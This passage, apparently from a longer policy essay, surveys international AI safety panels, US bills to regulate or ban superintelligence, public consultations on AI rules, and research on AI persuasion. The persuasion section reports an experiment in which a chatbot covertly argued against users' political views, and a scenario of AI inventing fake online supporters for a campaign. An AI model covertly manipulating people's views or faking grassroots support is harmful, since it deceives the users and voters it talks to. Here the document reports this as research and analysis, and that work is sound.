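Governments at the first international summit on AI safety, held in Britain in November 2023, backed a plan for a shared account of the evidence. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 and whose second appeared in February 2026. Bengio chairs it, about 100 specialists contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated people to advise them. The report assesses what AI can do, what might go wrong and how well precautions work. It does not recommend policies,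 and it leaves governments to judge which risks are acceptable.

Bengio also signed the call for a prohibition, so critics of that campaign may doubt that he can summarise the evidence neutrally. Critics of Kantrowitz's science court had a similar doubt about any expert judge. But excluding everyone who has taken a public position would rule out many of the most knowledgeable people. A better safeguard is to have people who disagree with the chair write and review the text, and the report has contributors with a wide range of views.

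The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals rather than government representatives, and each year they summarise the evidence for a meeting of all UN member states. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI, much as the Asilomar conference excluded biological warfare.

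These panels could help show whether the statement's first condition has been met. If they reported year after year that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system, a claim of scientific consensus on its safety would be hard to defend. But neither panel can forbid anything, and it is difficult to name a law that exists because of them.

### Bills before the US Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three detailed bills that would give an expert regulator real power over advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright. None of the four has become law.

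| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would examine models | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | Could block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and a power to block release |
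| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | A new federal department | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and approval for other advanced models |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three regulatory bills. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. The regulator could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new capabilities and require humans to oversee the work, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

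Republican Celeste Maloy, one of the bill's sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it would bring "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. This would make the government less dependent on what developers choose to report. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may grow close to it. The independent organisations in the other two bills would be tempted to favour the companies if the companies chose and paid them.

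The Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business, which can conflict with regulating safety. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture had a similar conflict over beef. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary, a politician appointed by the president, would decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. That would make someone accountable for judging whether the risk is acceptable, but it would also let a secretary who wants to win the AI race overrule worried evaluators.

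The bill's timing is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this far too slow, given how quickly AI is advancing.

All three bills would let states pass stronger laws. Jay Obernolte and other members introduced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 that aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Letting states pass stronger laws matters to supporters of referendums because 21 states let citizens propose laws by initiative. If federal law overrode stricter state rules, there would be little point in trying again with a measure like Oldham's.

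### Sanders's ban

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders first announced his plan in a post on X, saying that the people of America and the world "must determine that future". Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a new cabinet-level agency advised by a board of AI experts, but the bill would not give the public a direct vote. Development of advanced AI would pause until the agency had written its rules. Anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and an offending company would face the "corporate death penalty".

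The bill also differs from the *Statement on Superintelligence* in having no condition for lifting the ban. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, the ban would remain until Congress repealed it. This difference may be small in practice, because Congress can repeal any law and could also ignore the statement's conditions.

The definition of superintelligence matters more. The statement's supporters mean a system that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, but the bill covers one that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's Astra model might already count as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI roughly as capable as people. A court that agreed with him might find that the permanent ban covered a product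 already on sale.

Some of the people who build these systems support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Their support makes it harder to describe the ban as a panic among people who know nothing about AI. They may not be typical of their colleagues, though, because employees content with the current path had no reason to add their names in support.

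When Sanders introduced the bill in September, Cappelletti gave it little chance in a Republican Congress and wrote that President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. By December the debate had shifted somewhat towards regulation. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe the act's licensing rules as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January.

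### What happened when companies and governments asked the public

AI companies have run several experiments in which the public helped write the rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched Anthropic's own rules, and the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic found that a research model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on the company's rules, and was equally good at language and mathematics. The company kept its own list for its products but later added a principle on disability that came from the experiment.

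OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their judgments with its published rules for its models, and changed some of those rules. Both companies decided which suggestions to accept. These exercises are closest to consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

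The consultations also concerned how a chatbot should behave. None asked participants whether the company should build a more powerful model at all, the question on which the public's judgement about acceptable risk would matter most. A company may reasonably think that governments should decide this, but if it consults the public only on smaller matters, it cannot claim public consent to the larger risk.

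Some citizens' panels have considered wider questions. During the 2023 summit in Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public to follow the events around it and write recommendations, which governments had no duty to answer. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU's council of ministers, asked 60 residents chosen by lot to spend three weekends discussing the EU's policy on AI. The European Parliament had already passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, by the time they reported, so their advice could affect how governments applied the law or what they did next, but not the text itself.

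Formal consultations attract more submissions than a panel has members, but they seldom reach a cross-section of the public. Aaronson and Moreno examined three consultations in *Lost in Translation* (2025). The United States asked in 2024 about AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) anyone can download. Australia asked in 2023 how to support responsible AI, and Colombia sought comments on a plan for adopting AI ethically. Australia received 510 submissions, or roughly one for every 50,000 people. The United States received 326, or roughly one per million people, and Colombia received 73, or roughly one per 700,000.

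The respondents also differed by country. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments but only 36 per cent of the published Australian ones, while academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments had advertised its consultation widely and that officials did not appear to respond to what they heard. They concluded that consultations like these were unlikely to build trust in AI or in how governments regulate it.

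A consultation that draws few responses can still be useful, since one well-informed comment can expose a mistake. It is also hard to tell whether officials have listened. Anonymous contributors to the American consultation strongly supported openly available models, and in July 2024 the government advised against restricting them for the time being. Those comments may have helped, but technology companies had argued for the same policy. Australia's consultation seemed to influence policy when the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but the government dropped the plan in December 2025, so the consultation had no lasting effect on the law.

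### AI as a campaigner

AI could also influence how people vote on AI, or on any other dangerous technology. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are important evidence because giving away money takes more commitment than changing a survey answer.

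Secret persuasion by a chatbot had much less effect than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This may be partly because the covert chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject.

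One point can still decide a vote as close as Austria's in 1978. By the experiment's figures, a chatbot that openly argued with one voter in 20 would move average opinion about as much as a covertly persuasive one that every voter used (0.05 × 21 ≈ 1). The open campaign would be cheaper and legal in most places, so a rule against hidden persuasion would not restrict the stronger method.

If both sides used chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out. This is less likely in a vote on AI itself, because the companies with the most to lose would own some of the most persuasive systems. Voters might also learn from a chatbot that argued honestly, as they do from Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. But an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

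The political scientist David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that the danger begins before the campaign. Drafting a popular initiative that would survive a court challenge used to require lawyers, and gathering signatures required a large organisation. AI can now write the text in seconds, identify likely supporters and send volunteers to their doors at the best time. It can also invent thousands of online supporters to make a small campaign look like a mass movement. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where such a campaign wins 58 per cent of the vote for mass deportations, and violent protests and a constitutional crisis follow.

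His scenario assumes that fake supporters and tailored messages would work very well. Covert argument had only a weak effect in the 2026 experiment, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, although the experiment tested one chatbot talking to each person, not a crowd of invented neighbours. Oldham's initiatives also suggest that writing a proposal is easier than collecting signatures for it. He had two complete texts, but he still needed more than half a million Californians to sign each one. If AI did make signatures much cheaper to collect, small groups could force votes that only rich organisations can afford now. Matsusaka might welcome that, but voters would have more complicated proposals to study in the same amount of time.

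Altman proposes labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for campaigns that invent supporters, and a compulsory period of moderated public debate after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote. He accepts that people can already remove some digital labels. The debate period would not depend on detecting fakes, and it would give opponents time to answer a sudden surge of support. For the 2026 election, California's rules left 131 days between the signature verification deadline and the vote, but did not require anyone to use that time for debate instead of advertising.
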